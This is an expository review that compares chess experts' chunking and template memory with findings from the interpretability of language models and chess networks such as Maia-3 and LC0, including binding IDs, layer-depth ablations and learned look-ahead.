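If a network stored its knowledge as templates, one feature might represent a template's core, and others would represent what currently fills each slot. A researcher who listed each feature only as on or off would miss which features are alternative values for the same slot, such as the features for a rook's five possible squares.

A list of active features can still describe one filled template quite well, because the core and one filler per slot are active. The list fails when two things of the same kind appear together. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand. A researcher who knows only that the features for Alice, Bob, France and Thailand are active can't tell who lives where. The network must also represent which filler belongs to which person, and researchers call this binding. We should therefore expect a network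 to represent a filler and its slot separately, so that an experimenter can change one without changing the other.

### How language models bind names to facts

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested this on texts like the one about Alice and Bob. They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the activations of both the person and the country. The activations for country *a* in pair *k* would then be

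*f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*),

where *f*(*a*) represents the country and *b*(*k*) is the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country with Bob's tag.

They first replaced the activations for France with those for the country in the same position in another text. The language model LLaMA-30b answered as if Alice lived in the other country, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. They then changed where in the text the model registered each person and country. This made little difference, so the model wasn't simply matching each person with the nearest country.

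In the most telling experiment, they swapped only the tags. They averaged over many texts to estimate the difference between the second tag and the first, added this difference to the activations for the first country, and subtracted it from those for the second. If the model uses tags to match people with countries, it should now pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the people's tags instead should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore the original pairs.

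| Tags swapped | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

*Accuracy is measured against the original text.*

Accuracy stayed at 97% or higher when random vectors replaced the tags. This is strong causal evidence that the model represents a filler separately from what it belongs to. The model also binds new pairs as it reads, without changing any weights, much as a player fills a slot without learning a new chunk. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, and tags from one task also worked in others. In one question-answering task, however, they found that a model used a different method.

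A model that reads from left to right can't store the country at the person's name, because it processes the name before the country. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the name can still serve as an address that a later part of the text links to the country. The activations for "Alice" may therefore still contribute to the answer even if a probe fails to find "France" in them.

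### Three ways to find the right pair

Later work found that tags are only part of the explanation. The tags seem to record the order of the pairs, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) calls them order-IDs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether order is enough when a text contains many pairs. The study used nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and lists of up to 20 groups.

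Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed a test in which each possible mechanism would lead to a different answer. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, the second person is Ann, who loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the model's activations at the end of the second text into its run on the first, just before the model would retrieve the answer.

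- If the activations identify the second pair in the list, the model should answer "jam". This is the positional mechanism.
- If they identify Ann, it should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first text. This is the lexical mechanism.
- If they point directly to the word "pie", it should answer "pie". This is the reflexive mechanism.

Models used all three mechanisms. In the smallest model, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied most closely, position determined the answer almost completely for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of answers for groups in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position, which suggests that the model represented position only roughly. The other two mechanisms were more exact and compensated for much of this imprecision.

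The model needs the reflexive mechanism, even though the mechanism appears to need the answer in advance. When the question is who loves tea, the model has processed "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so "Tim" can't carry information about tea. The model first has to work out a pointer to "Tim" and then use it to retrieve the name. To check that the activations held a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied activations for an answer that did not occur in the first text. The model didn't give that answer, but it did when they copied activations from one layer later.

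They also built a simple mathematical model that combines the three mechanisms. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the language model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only exact position (which pair in the list) scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. Exact position is easy to name and explains short lists well, so a researcher looking for legible variables who studied only lists of two or three pairs could mistake it for the whole mechanism.

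In the multiple-board experiments, people also recalled the first and last boards best. Gobet explains this by the joint use of short-term and long-term memory. The similar pattern in language models is explained differently, by the fact that they represent position imprecisely, so it is weak evidence that people and models store information in similar ways.

### When a network learns variables

CHREST creates a slot only after its input has varied enough around a fixed pattern. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) reports something similar in small networks trained from scratch to continue sequences of arbitrary symbols. Each problem gave an example of the form ABA or ABB, then the first two symbols of a new sequence, which the network had to complete by the same rule.

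A network could solve this with variables that represent the roles A and B, whatever symbols fill them. To test this, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third symbol over many ABA examples and over many ABB examples. They then subtracted one average from a new problem's activations and added the other. If the network represents the role separately from the symbol, this should switch its answer to the other rule's.

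With a vocabulary of 50 symbols, this never worked. It worked in 5% of cases with 100 symbols and in nearly all cases with 500 or more. With 100 symbols, going from two rules to ten raised the success rate from 5% to 95%. When every symbol always played the same role in training, the rate fell from 98% to almost zero. On a second task, in which networks had to bind arbitrary names to attributes, it fell from 100% to 44%.

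Variation therefore helps these networks learn variables, as the rule for creating slots would suggest. This seems to be due to the data rather than the network's design, because a network without attention also learned variables. Unlike in CHREST, however, there is no fixed threshold. Networks with small vocabularies first solved the task without variables and developed them only after much longer training. Li and Webb caution that they used small networks and simple tasks, and that large models apply such rules differently.

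If the same holds for chess, a network should learn variables where pieces vary freely around a stable structure and specific patterns where they don't. Researchers could find both formats in one network, just as template theory proposes that masters use both.

### Values that lie on a curve

Some variables have ordered values, and a network can represent this order in the shape of its activations. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. When the researchers moved the activations to a different point on the circle, the models changed their answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so no single direction can represent the whole variable. Seven on-or-off features could identify the days but would not represent that Sunday is next to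 Monday.

Anthropic's 2025 study of line breaks describes another legible variable, which has many more values than the weekday. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters a line already contains to determine whether the next word fits. Its activations move along a curve as the count rises. Each dictionary feature covers only one stretch of this curve, so a researcher who looked at the features one at a time would see many narrow detectors and could miss the count.

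Binding IDs also have a continuous structure. Feng and Steinhardt found that mixtures of two binding IDs work as binding IDs, while random vectors don't, and that a model confuses two binding IDs more easily when they are close together. This suggests that the model marks each pair with a point in a shared space rather than using a fixed set of separate slots.

### Where the likeness ends

Binding in language models resembles filling a slot, but it lacks the rest of the template. A template's slots belong to a particular core the player has learned, and each slot accepts only one kind of content. Binding IDs can connect almost any name to almost any attribute, including pairs the model has never seen together. Weekdays and line lengths are variables with values, but researchers haven't shown that they belong to a larger stored pattern.

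No one has yet shown that a network learns a core with default slot values. The nearest result may come from Li and Webb, who trained networks on data in which each symbol always had the same role. These networks came to expect the usual role, but those with a small vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. A template's default, by contrast, should give way as soon as the player sees something else.

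Chess networks such as LC0 may have little use for templates. LC0 keeps separate activations for every square, so it doesn't need a slot to record where a rook stands. It also receives the whole board as input, while defaults are most useful to a player who has only glanced at it. Language models are more promising, because texts leave out much that readers take for granted. A researcher could give a model many descriptions of a familiar kind of event, each missing one usual detail. If the model has a default for that detail, the features for it should be active anyway, and they should change when the text mentions something unusual instead.

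## How early experts and networks recognise a pattern

Strong chess players can take in much of a position at a glance. In 1973 the psychologist Ellis showed players miniature boards of 4 by 4 squares, each with a common pattern of eight white pieces, for as little as 150 milliseconds. Class A players remembered 6.7 of the eight pieces on average, and players of class D or below remembered 4.5. They had no time to look around the board, because a fixation, the pause between two eye movements, usually lasts longer than 150 milliseconds. The result roughly fits CHREST, which takes about 100 milliseconds to recognise the five pieces of a castled king. But recognition may have taken longer than 150 milliseconds, because players could keep working with the image after the board disappeared.

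Masters also take in full boards quickly. After one second of viewing, they placed about 70% of 26 pieces correctly, and after two seconds nearly 90%. When Gobet and Simon varied the viewing time, five masters did about as well after one second as eight experts did after ten, and only slightly worse than seven class A players after thirty. This speed is another difficulty for Ericsson and Kintsch's mental board, because a player who stored 18 pieces one at a time in one second would have about 55 milliseconds for each.

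### What experts take in with one fixation

Recall scores depend on both perception and memory, so other researchers measured where players look and how much they take in. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (2001), Reingold, Charness and colleagues used a task that requires no chess knowledge. Two versions of a board with 20 pieces alternated on a screen, one second each, with a brief blank between them. One piece changed type but kept its colour, such as a knight becoming a bishop, and the player had to find it. The researchers made the random boards by exchanging pieces between occupied squares, which removed the chess relations between pieces but kept the same squares occupied.

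In the main part of the experiment, players could identify only the pieces inside a circular window that followed their gaze, because grey blobs replaced the others. The researchers enlarged the window when a player was slower than without it and shrank it when the player was faster. The player's visual span is the window size that no longer affected the player's speed.

The eight experts, rated 2200 to 2400, had a much larger span on real boards than the eight intermediate players and sixteen novices, but no larger a span on random boards. They were the only group that found changes faster on real boards than on random ones. These results rule out generally better eyesight as the explanation. They don't fully separate perception from memory, because the player has to compare each image with the one before the blank.

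The researchers gave 40 other people a second task that required almost no memory. The board had only nine squares, with a black king in an upper corner and one or two white pieces, and the player had to decide whether the king was in check. Every trial began with the player looking at the central square, which was always empty. Experts took 861 milliseconds on average, intermediate players 1,087 and novices 1,207. Experts answered without moving their eyes in 15.9% of trials, compared with 2.6% for intermediate players and 1.6% for novices.

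When experts did move their eyes, they made fewer fixations than novices and looked between the pieces more often, as expected if they took in several pieces together. Their fixations lasted about as long as the novices' (274 and 281 milliseconds), so their advantage came from taking in more during each one. When letters replaced the usual chess symbols, the experts' eye movements changed more than the novices' did, but the corresponding differences in speed and accuracy were not statistically reliable.

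### Seeing several attacks at once

In a companion study, Reingold, Charness and others marked one of two possible attackers and asked players only whether that piece was giving check, so they could ignore the other. This helped novices but not experts. Experts were also slower to answer "no" when the other piece was giving check. Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, take this as evidence that experts register several attack relations in parallel and can't easily stop themselves from doing so.

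Reingold and Sheridan then tested players on double checks, in which two pieces attack the king at once. Each trial showed six 4-by-4 boards, only one of which contained a double check. Pieces were visible only on the board the player was looking at, so experts couldn't use their wider visual span to preview the next board.

| | Chess symbols | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (18) | 3.6 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
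| Novices (24) | 4.9 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

When pieces were shown as symbols, experts were faster than novices even on the boards that players viewed for the shortest time, and they more often needed only one fixation per board. With letters, experts had an advantage only on boards that players viewed for a long time. Reingold and Sheridan conclude that the stored patterns include how the pieces look. If experts stored only what a pattern means, letters should not have slowed them more than they slowed novices.

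That conclusion holds for part of the advantage. Experts were 1.3 seconds faster with symbols and still about 0.8 seconds faster with letters, so well over half of their advantage remained when the notation was unfamiliar. They seem to have both a fast route that depends on familiar shapes and a slower one that doesn't. The fast route has no obvious counterpart in LC0 or Maia-3, because both receive the type of each piece as numbers and don't have to recognise its shape.

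### Where expertise shows in the brain

Most brain-imaging studies of chess use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen to show where brain activity changes but is too slow to time those changes to a fraction of a second. Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, found that experts beat novices only on the search task specific to chess. In *It Takes Two* (Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues, 2011), recognising chess pieces and checks engaged areas on the left side of the brain in both experts and novices, and additional areas on the right only in experts. But no area clearly responded differently to judging a check and identifying a piece, so the extra activity can't be attributed to relations between pieces.

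The size of the board also seems to matter. *The temporo-parietal junction contributes to global gestalt perception* (Rennig, Bilalić and colleagues, 2013) pooled four experiments to study an area thought to help people see a scene as a whole. Activity in this area on the right side of the brain differed between experts and novices in all three tasks with a full board and in none of the three with a miniature board. This would fit an area that handles large arrangements, although one of the three full-board tasks was a control.

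Electrical recordings give the best evidence on timing. Reingold and Sheridan cite a 2013 experiment in which experts' and novices' responses to chess displays began to differ 240 milliseconds after the display appeared.

The difference therefore appears within one ordinary fixation, but apparently not in the brain's earliest stages of visual processing. Costantino and colleagues found the experts' stronger response to checkmates in intermediate visual areas and in later parietal and frontal areas. Those areas also distinguished types of mating attack more strongly in experts. A longer paper from the same project, *Low-Dimensional and Optimised Representations of High-Level Information in the Expert Brain* (2025), describes this as a shift from surface features to relations, and from sensory areas to general-purpose ones.

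These scans can't separate recognition from calculation. Players saw each board for 2.5 seconds and judged whether it was better for White than the one before, according to *Science of Chess*, an article on the Lichess website. That is long enough for a strong player to both recognise a mating pattern and calculate a move or two.

### The prediction for a network's layers

De Groot, and Chase and Simon, attributed much of a chess master's skill to perception. If a master recognises a tactical pattern almost immediately, a skilled network might form its tactical features in early layers and use them in later ones. In 2026, David Litman, a researcher at the Salk Institute, cited their work in predicting that tactical features would appear in earlier layers of Maia-3 as its rating input rose. Litman also expected fewer features to be active.

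Tom Griffiths, a professor at Princeton, gave Litman a similar argument that doesn't depend on psychology. A network can use a feature only in the layers after the one that computes it. If a network computes "this move forks the king and queen" in its third layer rather than its seventh, it has four more layers to work out whether the fork is worth playing. A stronger network should therefore compute such features in earlier layers.

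### Litman's test on Maia-3

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, got the opposite result. The study used a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. The attention in each layer consists of 16 separate heads, which makes 128 in all. Maia-3 represents a rating *k* as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play:

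*e*(*k*) = γ *e*(weak) + (1 − γ) *e*(strong), where γ = (5000 − *k*) / 5000.

The mixture is 86% weak at a rating of 700 and evenly split at 2500, so Litman could change the level of play without changing any of the network's weights.

The main test used forks in which a pawn, bishop, knight or rook moves to a defended square and attacks the king and queen at once. Litman collected 500 for each piece from games on Lichess. For every position, and for every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, Litman ablated each head in turn and measured how much the raw score of the forking move changed. If *m*(*l*) is the total size of these changes for the heads in layer *l*, the average depth is

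Σ *l* · *m*(*l*) / Σ *m*(*l*).

Litman's causal centre of mass is the average depth of the heads, weighted by their effects. It can rise even if nothing in the early layers changes. Suppose the heads in layers 2 and 6 each have a total effect of 1 and all others have none. The average depth is then 4. If the effect of layer 6 doubles and that of layer 2 stays the same, the average rises to 4.67.

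The table covers the positions in which the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating. The last column adds up Litman's figures for the five steps from 2000 to 2500.

| Forking piece | Positions | Shift in layers, 700 to 2500 | Part of the shift from 2000 to 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Knight | 368 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Rook | 238 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

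The average depth rose at all 18 steps for all four pieces. When Litman randomly shuffled the ratings within each position, shifts this large did not occur.

The last column matters more than the total for the question of expertise. Between 41% and 62% of each shift occurred below a rating of 1000, among settings that imitate beginners. Between a strong club player and a grandmaster, the average depth moved by about a tenth of a layer or less. The shift is still in the opposite direction to Litman's prediction, but the result is much more informative about the step from beginner to club player than from club player to master.

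### Which computations moved deeper

Every kind of move that Litman measured shifted towards later layers, including quiet moves that threaten nothing. The best alternative to a fork shifted by 0.22 to 0.29 layers, depending on the piece. This was about a third as far as the fork itself for knights, and up to half as far for other pieces. Much of the shift is therefore not specific to forks.

Litman also edited positions to separate a fork into its parts, for example by moving the enemy king to a nearby safe square so that the same move attacked only the queen. The knight fork shifted by 0.86 layers, more than the check alone (0.40) and the attack on the queen alone (0.34) combined. A knight's attack on two pieces other than the king and queen shifted by 0.56, which suggests that having two targets matters in itself.

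This comparison is not direct evidence for a chunk, because an average depth is a ratio, and the shifts of two parts need not add up to the shift of the whole even if the network sums their effects. The rook fork's shift of 0.52 was also smaller than the combined shifts of its parts (0.34 and 0.29). Litman suggests using transcoders to find out whether the network has a separate feature for the fork.

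The size of the shift depended on the kind of pattern, but apparently not on the number of moves to calculate. Litman used Lichess puzzles to measure how many layers further the solution shifted than the best other move in the same position. The excess was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. It was 0.30 for smothered mates and 0.51 for the knight forks from the main test.

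Individual attention heads help explain the result. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks by all four pieces at every rating. It seems to link valuable pieces that stand diagonally near each other. As the rating rose, two later heads, in layers 5 and 7, became four to eight times as influential on knight forks, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. The head in layer 5 connects squares a knight's move apart, often linking a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could fork it and another piece.

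Litman tentatively suggests that the early head finds something general, such as which pieces are worth attacking, and that the later heads do more precise work for particular pieces. The network adds to the early work rather than moving it to a later layer. This division of labour is plausible, but Litman did not test whether the later heads use the early head's output.

### Controls and limits

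Litman's results are good evidence that confidence doesn't explain why average depth increases with rating. Maia-3 assigns higher probabilities to good moves at higher ratings, and a higher probability might involve later layers whatever the move. Litman therefore examined moves that become less likely. Blunders that lose a piece became much less probable as the rating rose, yet their average depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers.

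Ablation might also give a misleading picture of depth, so Litman repeated the test with the logit lens, which treats intermediate activations as final and computes a score for each move from them. A fork's score reached 75% of its final value in later layers at higher ratings, and the rise was nearly steady for all four pieces. Unlike the ablation of attention heads, the logit lens also reflects the parts of each layer that work on one square at a time, but it can't detect a feature that the network stores in a form its output step doesn't read.

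Litman worked alone and used one main model size, though early results from versions with 5 million and 79 million parameters are consistent with the main results. Every result also depends on the code that identifies forks, which Litman says could be better.

The rating setting is a larger problem for the comparison with people. Maia-3 uses the same weights to predict the moves of a 700-rated player and a 2500-rated player, so whatever it learned about forks is available at every setting. A beginner, however, has never learned patterns that a master knows. Litman's test shows how the network's use of its knowledge changes with the level it imitates, which may differ from how a person's knowledge changes with practice.

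Another limitation is that the prediction concerns the layer in which a tactical feature forms, while ablation shows which heads affect the score of the final move. If a network formed a fork feature early and then used it more in later layers, ablating the later heads would have more effect and the average depth would rise. The logit lens has the same limitation, because a move's score can settle long after the network has detected the fork.

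For a direct test, researchers could train several networks of the same design to different playing strengths. They could then train a probe on each layer to detect squares from which a knight can fork the king and queen, and compare the first layer where a probe succeeds in each network. To interpret success in early layers, they would also need a probe on the raw board, which Lomasov and colleagues did not have.

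### Layer depth and perceptual speed

Even a clear result would not settle whether a layer is comparable to a moment of human perception. Maia-3 runs all eight layers for every position at every rating, so the 2500 setting is no slower than the 700 setting. Depth is the number of steps that must happen in order, while human response time also depends on how long each step takes and how often the player looks again.

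Much of the expert's measured advantage comes from seeing more of the board in each fixation and needing fewer fixations. Maia-3 receives all 64 squares at once, and its attention heads can process many relations in parallel, so it begins with the wide span that people acquire through practice. The eye-movement results therefore give little reason to expect tactical features in layer 2 rather than layer 5.

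A whole pass through Maia-3 may correspond better to a single fixation. If so, an expert could do more processing in each fixation and need fewer of them, and would be both faster and "deeper" than a novice. The brain studies give this some support, because the effects of expertise appear within a quarter of a second but mostly in areas beyond the first visual ones. This interpretation also removes the apparent conflict between Litman's result and the psychology research. But it was made after the result, and fast perception would have been just as easy to reconcile with tactical features moving earlier.

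Litman draws a different parallel with human players, which is that stronger players plan further ahead. But that parallel is about calculating moves, and the puzzle results show no sign that longer calculations shifted more.

### Comparing expert brains with chess networks

One research project has compared brains and chess networks directly. In *The Effects of Learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*, Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2024) joined two networks. One had learned to list the pieces in a picture of a board, and the other was a version of AlphaZero trained on labelled examples instead of its own games. They showed the combined network 5,000 boards and measured which boards produced similar activations in each layer. In early layers, similarity depended mostly on how the pictures looked, while in later layers it depended more on how Stockfish evaluated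 the position.

They found a similar order in the brains of 20 experts and 13 novices, with areas towards the back mostly representing appearance and areas further forward representing strategic information. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers built the order into the network by putting the picture-reading part first. A 2025 conference abstract by Costantino, Gunay and colleagues, which has the same title but includes 20 novices, reports that expertise makes relevant properties easier to separate at later stages in both brains and networks, but it gives no effect sizes.

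The project has also found that experts' brain activity varies along fewer dimensions than novices'. It measured this with the participation ratio, (Σ λ)² / Σ λ², where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. With 40 boards there are at most 39 such directions, so the ratio ranges from 1, if all the variation is along one direction, to 39, if it is spread equally across all of them. Costantino and colleagues connect the lower ratio in experts to chunks and templates, which pack more information into fewer units.

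The choice of boards could also explain the low ratio. Half of them contained a checkmate, and the players judged which boards were better. If the difference between checkmate and no checkmate accounted for half of the variation in an expert's activity, and the other 38 directions shared the rest equally, the ratio would fall to about 4. An expert could therefore remember many thousands of specific patterns and still show a low ratio on these 40 boards. A more varied set of positions, without one dominant distinction, would better test how experts store chess patterns.

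The project's comparison of mistakes has a similar weakness. On the 40 boards, the experts' errors were closer to LC0's, and the novices' were closer to those of the weaker AlphaZero version. Costantino and colleagues suggest that a network may need long training without human labels to behave like an expert. But they measured the distance between human and network answers, and any two players who get nearly everything right will be close by that measure, even if they reach their answers differently. LC0 was almost perfect on the larger set of 5,000 boards, while the AlphaZero version was right only 58% of the time. To show that experts and networks are alike in more than accuracy, the researchers would have to compare experts with several networks that make the same number of mistakes and see whether they fail on the same boards.

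## Recognising a good move and working it out

Promising moves come to an expert's mind through quick recognition, but players also test moves by imagining what would follow. A system that chose its moves purely by recognition would need features only for patterns on the board, while one that looks ahead would also need features for future moves and the positions they lead to.

Chunking theory connects recognising a good move with working it out. As Gobet explains, Chase and Simon proposed that a player can turn recognised chunks into an image in a "mind's eye" and move the pieces there. The player can then recognise more chunks in the imagined position, and these suggest further moves. If so, experts don't need a separate store of knowledge for looking ahead, because they can apply the same patterns to imagined positions.

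### How far ahead strong players look

De Groot asked five grandmasters and five players of expert strength to think aloud while they chose a move. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) reports that both groups looked about equally far ahead, examined a similar number of positions, rarely more than a hundred, and proposed a similar number of candidate moves. The grandmasters still chose better moves, decided faster and spent their time on more relevant lines.

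Holding objected that ten players were too few to reveal a difference, and some later studies that included weaker players did find one. Charness suggested that depth increases up to expert level and then stays the same. He also followed one Canadian player for nine years, as the player's rating rose from about 1600 to about 2300, and found no significant increase in depth. Following one player removes differences between people, but it provides only one case. The result also doesn't fit Charness's suggestion perfectly, since a player rated 1600 is still some way below expert level, so depth should have increased somewhat.

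SEARCH, Gobet's computer model of search, predicts that search depth keeps increasing with skill, but by less and less. In the model, imagining a move takes two seconds, and judging a position by general rules takes ten. The player's mental image of the position also fades with time. A player who knows more patterns can often skip the rules and search deeper before the image becomes too blurred to use.

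Evidence from fast games can be read as support for either search or pattern recognition. The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' games at about three minutes per move with games at less than 30 seconds per move. Blunders rose from 5.02 to 6.85 per 1,000 moves in the faster games. Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence for search, while Gobet and Charness think it favours pattern recognition, because such a large cut in time added fewer than two blunders per 1,000 moves. But the increase was still 36%, and a count of blunders leaves out smaller mistakes. Grandmasters probably recognise a sound move most of the time and have to search for one the rest of the time.

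Players can also find good moves in positions that they hardly recognise. In an experiment with partly random positions, stronger players recalled no more than weaker ones after a brief look, but chose better moves after a few minutes. When Schultetus and Charness repeated the experiment, they tested recall again after the players had chosen a move, and the stronger players remembered more on this second test. They had apparently formed new patterns through their analysis.

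### Planning depth in a simpler game

The clearest evidence that practice deepens planning comes from van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. Instead of asking players what they were thinking, they fitted a model to each player's moves. The model gives every position a value

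*V* = Σ *wᵢ* *nᵢ* + noise,

where *nᵢ* is the number of times that feature *i* appears on the board and *wᵢ* is its weight. It then extends the most promising line of play step by step, abandons poor lines and sometimes overlooks a feature. Planning depth is the length of the best line it has found when it stops.

Thirty people played for five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer features. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of the 90 Elo points gained to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The weights did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, depth also increased by a little under one move over 80 games, and the weights improved too.

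These results conflict with de Groot's less than they seem to. Van Opheusden and colleagues followed people from their first games to about their hundredth, while de Groot compared strong players with even stronger ones. Both could be right if how far ahead players look increases early and then levels off. Litman's shift towards later layers in Maia-3 was also concentrated at the lowest ratings, though using later layers is not the same as looking further ahead.

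The studies also measured depth differently. De Groot counted the moves that players mentioned, and players may not mention a reply that they take for granted. Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred depth from players' choices, so their estimates depend on their model. Those estimates, four to six moves, are larger than players' own accounts suggest, partly because the model often keeps searching after its decision is settled. Adding a rule for stopping earlier lowered the estimates, but they still increased with practice.

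Players may plan more deeply because they recognise patterns better. Experienced players were better at reconstructing the features that the model uses, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper recognition lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) accept that players of this game search more deeply as they improve. We therefore can't tell from depth alone whether a player has learned patterns or a better method of search.

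### A future move in LC0's activations

When LC0 plays without search, any look-ahead has to happen within the network's layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed evidence of such look-ahead in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that had one winning line and that LC0 solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White mates with a rook on h4, which is the third move if each side's moves are counted separately.

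Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input. For each position, they made a small change, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered LC0's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran LC0 on the original position and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If the probability of the right move fell sharply, the original activations for that square had held information LC0 needed.

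In the middle layers, patching the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the correct first move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by an average of 1.88, equivalent to lowering the move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, averaged a reduction of only 0.55.

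A single attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues set only that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values. In more than 10% of puzzles, this had an effect at least as large as lowering the right move's probability from 50% to 18%.

They also trained a probe to read out the third move. Given the first move's landing square, it gives every square *y* a score

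(*U h*(*y*)) · (*V h*(first)) + *c*,

where *h* stands for a square's activations and *U*, *V* and *c* are learned. The square with the highest score is the predicted landing square, and a second step of the same form finds where the piece comes from. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of LC0. LC0 therefore represents the future move in a form that a simple comparison of two squares can recover.

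But a stored pattern could produce much of this evidence, since a network that recognised the whole combination of knight sacrifice and rook mate might also mark h4 as important. Results from other attention heads make this less likely as a full explanation. LC0 has about 80 heads that roughly follow the movement of a knight, bishop or rook. For puzzles where the third move is a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from passing on information from that move's landing square. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. LC0 thus seems to work out what a rook would do on h4 using the same heads it uses for rooks already on the board.

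*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced future moves further, using probes that could still detect the seventh move, though with low accuracy. When a position had two about equally good lines, disrupting the third move of one line often made LC0 more likely to choose the other, so LC0 represents more than one line.

These effects were strongest when the opponent captured on the square the first piece had just reached and the next move went to a different square, as in a typical sacrifice. The same head in layer 12 responded to this pattern whether it occurred at the start of a line or two moves later. That looks like a reusable method, but one for a familiar kind of sequence. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Patching also showed no significant direct role for the opponent's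 replies when they went to squares not used by the other moves, although a player who looks ahead would have to consider them.

### When later layers override the right move

LC0 sometimes finds the winning move in its middle or later layers and then plays something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studied this by reading a move from each layer with the logit lens. The intermediate moves make sense as chess. In one mate-in-two puzzle, LC0 favoured greedy captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12 and the correct knight sacrifice at the end. Playing strength rose from about 990 Elo at layer 5 to 1,080 at layer 10 and 1,670 at the second-to-last layer, and the full network reached about 2,270.

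The researchers call a puzzle forgotten if an intermediate layer solves it but the full network does not. LC0 solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The reported effects of a later intervention imply that about 450 of the puzzles were forgotten, or roughly two in five of LC0's failures. The researchers then applied Jenner and colleagues' selection rules to a larger collection, which gave 8,648 forgotten positions and 23,601 solved ones. These rules favour hard tactical positions, so the ratio of forgotten to solved positions is weak evidence about ordinary games.

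| Property of the forgotten positions | Share |
|---|---|
| The winning line involves a sacrifice | 87.3% |
| The correct move is a capture | 77.9% |
| The correct move is a check | 76.9% |
| LC0 plays a quiet move instead | 68.3% |
| The winning line ends in checkmate | 45.6% |

The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were also present in the forgotten positions. The third move's square was again unusually influential, and probes identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved positions. This suggests that luck doesn't fully explain how an intermediate layer found these moves, though it might explain some of them, especially since the earlier layers favour attacking play. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final step, which processes each square separately, removed it.

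The researchers cut the layer-12 connection in cases where patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. The right move lost first place in only 29.9% of these cases, so something else usually supported it too. Other connections may carry the same information, or recognised patterns may favour the same move.

To find out what overrides the solution, the researchers measured how each layer's choices would change properties such as king safety. They used the scoring terms of an older version of Stockfish. For a property *c*, the expected change is

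Δ*c* = Σ *p*(*m*) [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before)],

where *p*(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*. Earlier layers favoured threats against the opponent, and late layers gave more weight to the safety of LC0's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then shifted the activations at layer 13 to make LC0 give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten positions and raised the solve rate on the general set from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random shifts helped much less. However, the targeted shift also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that LC0 had not solved at any layer, so it does more than recover forgotten solutions. It makes LC0 play more aggressively, which helps in puzzles because so many of them are solved with a sacrifice.

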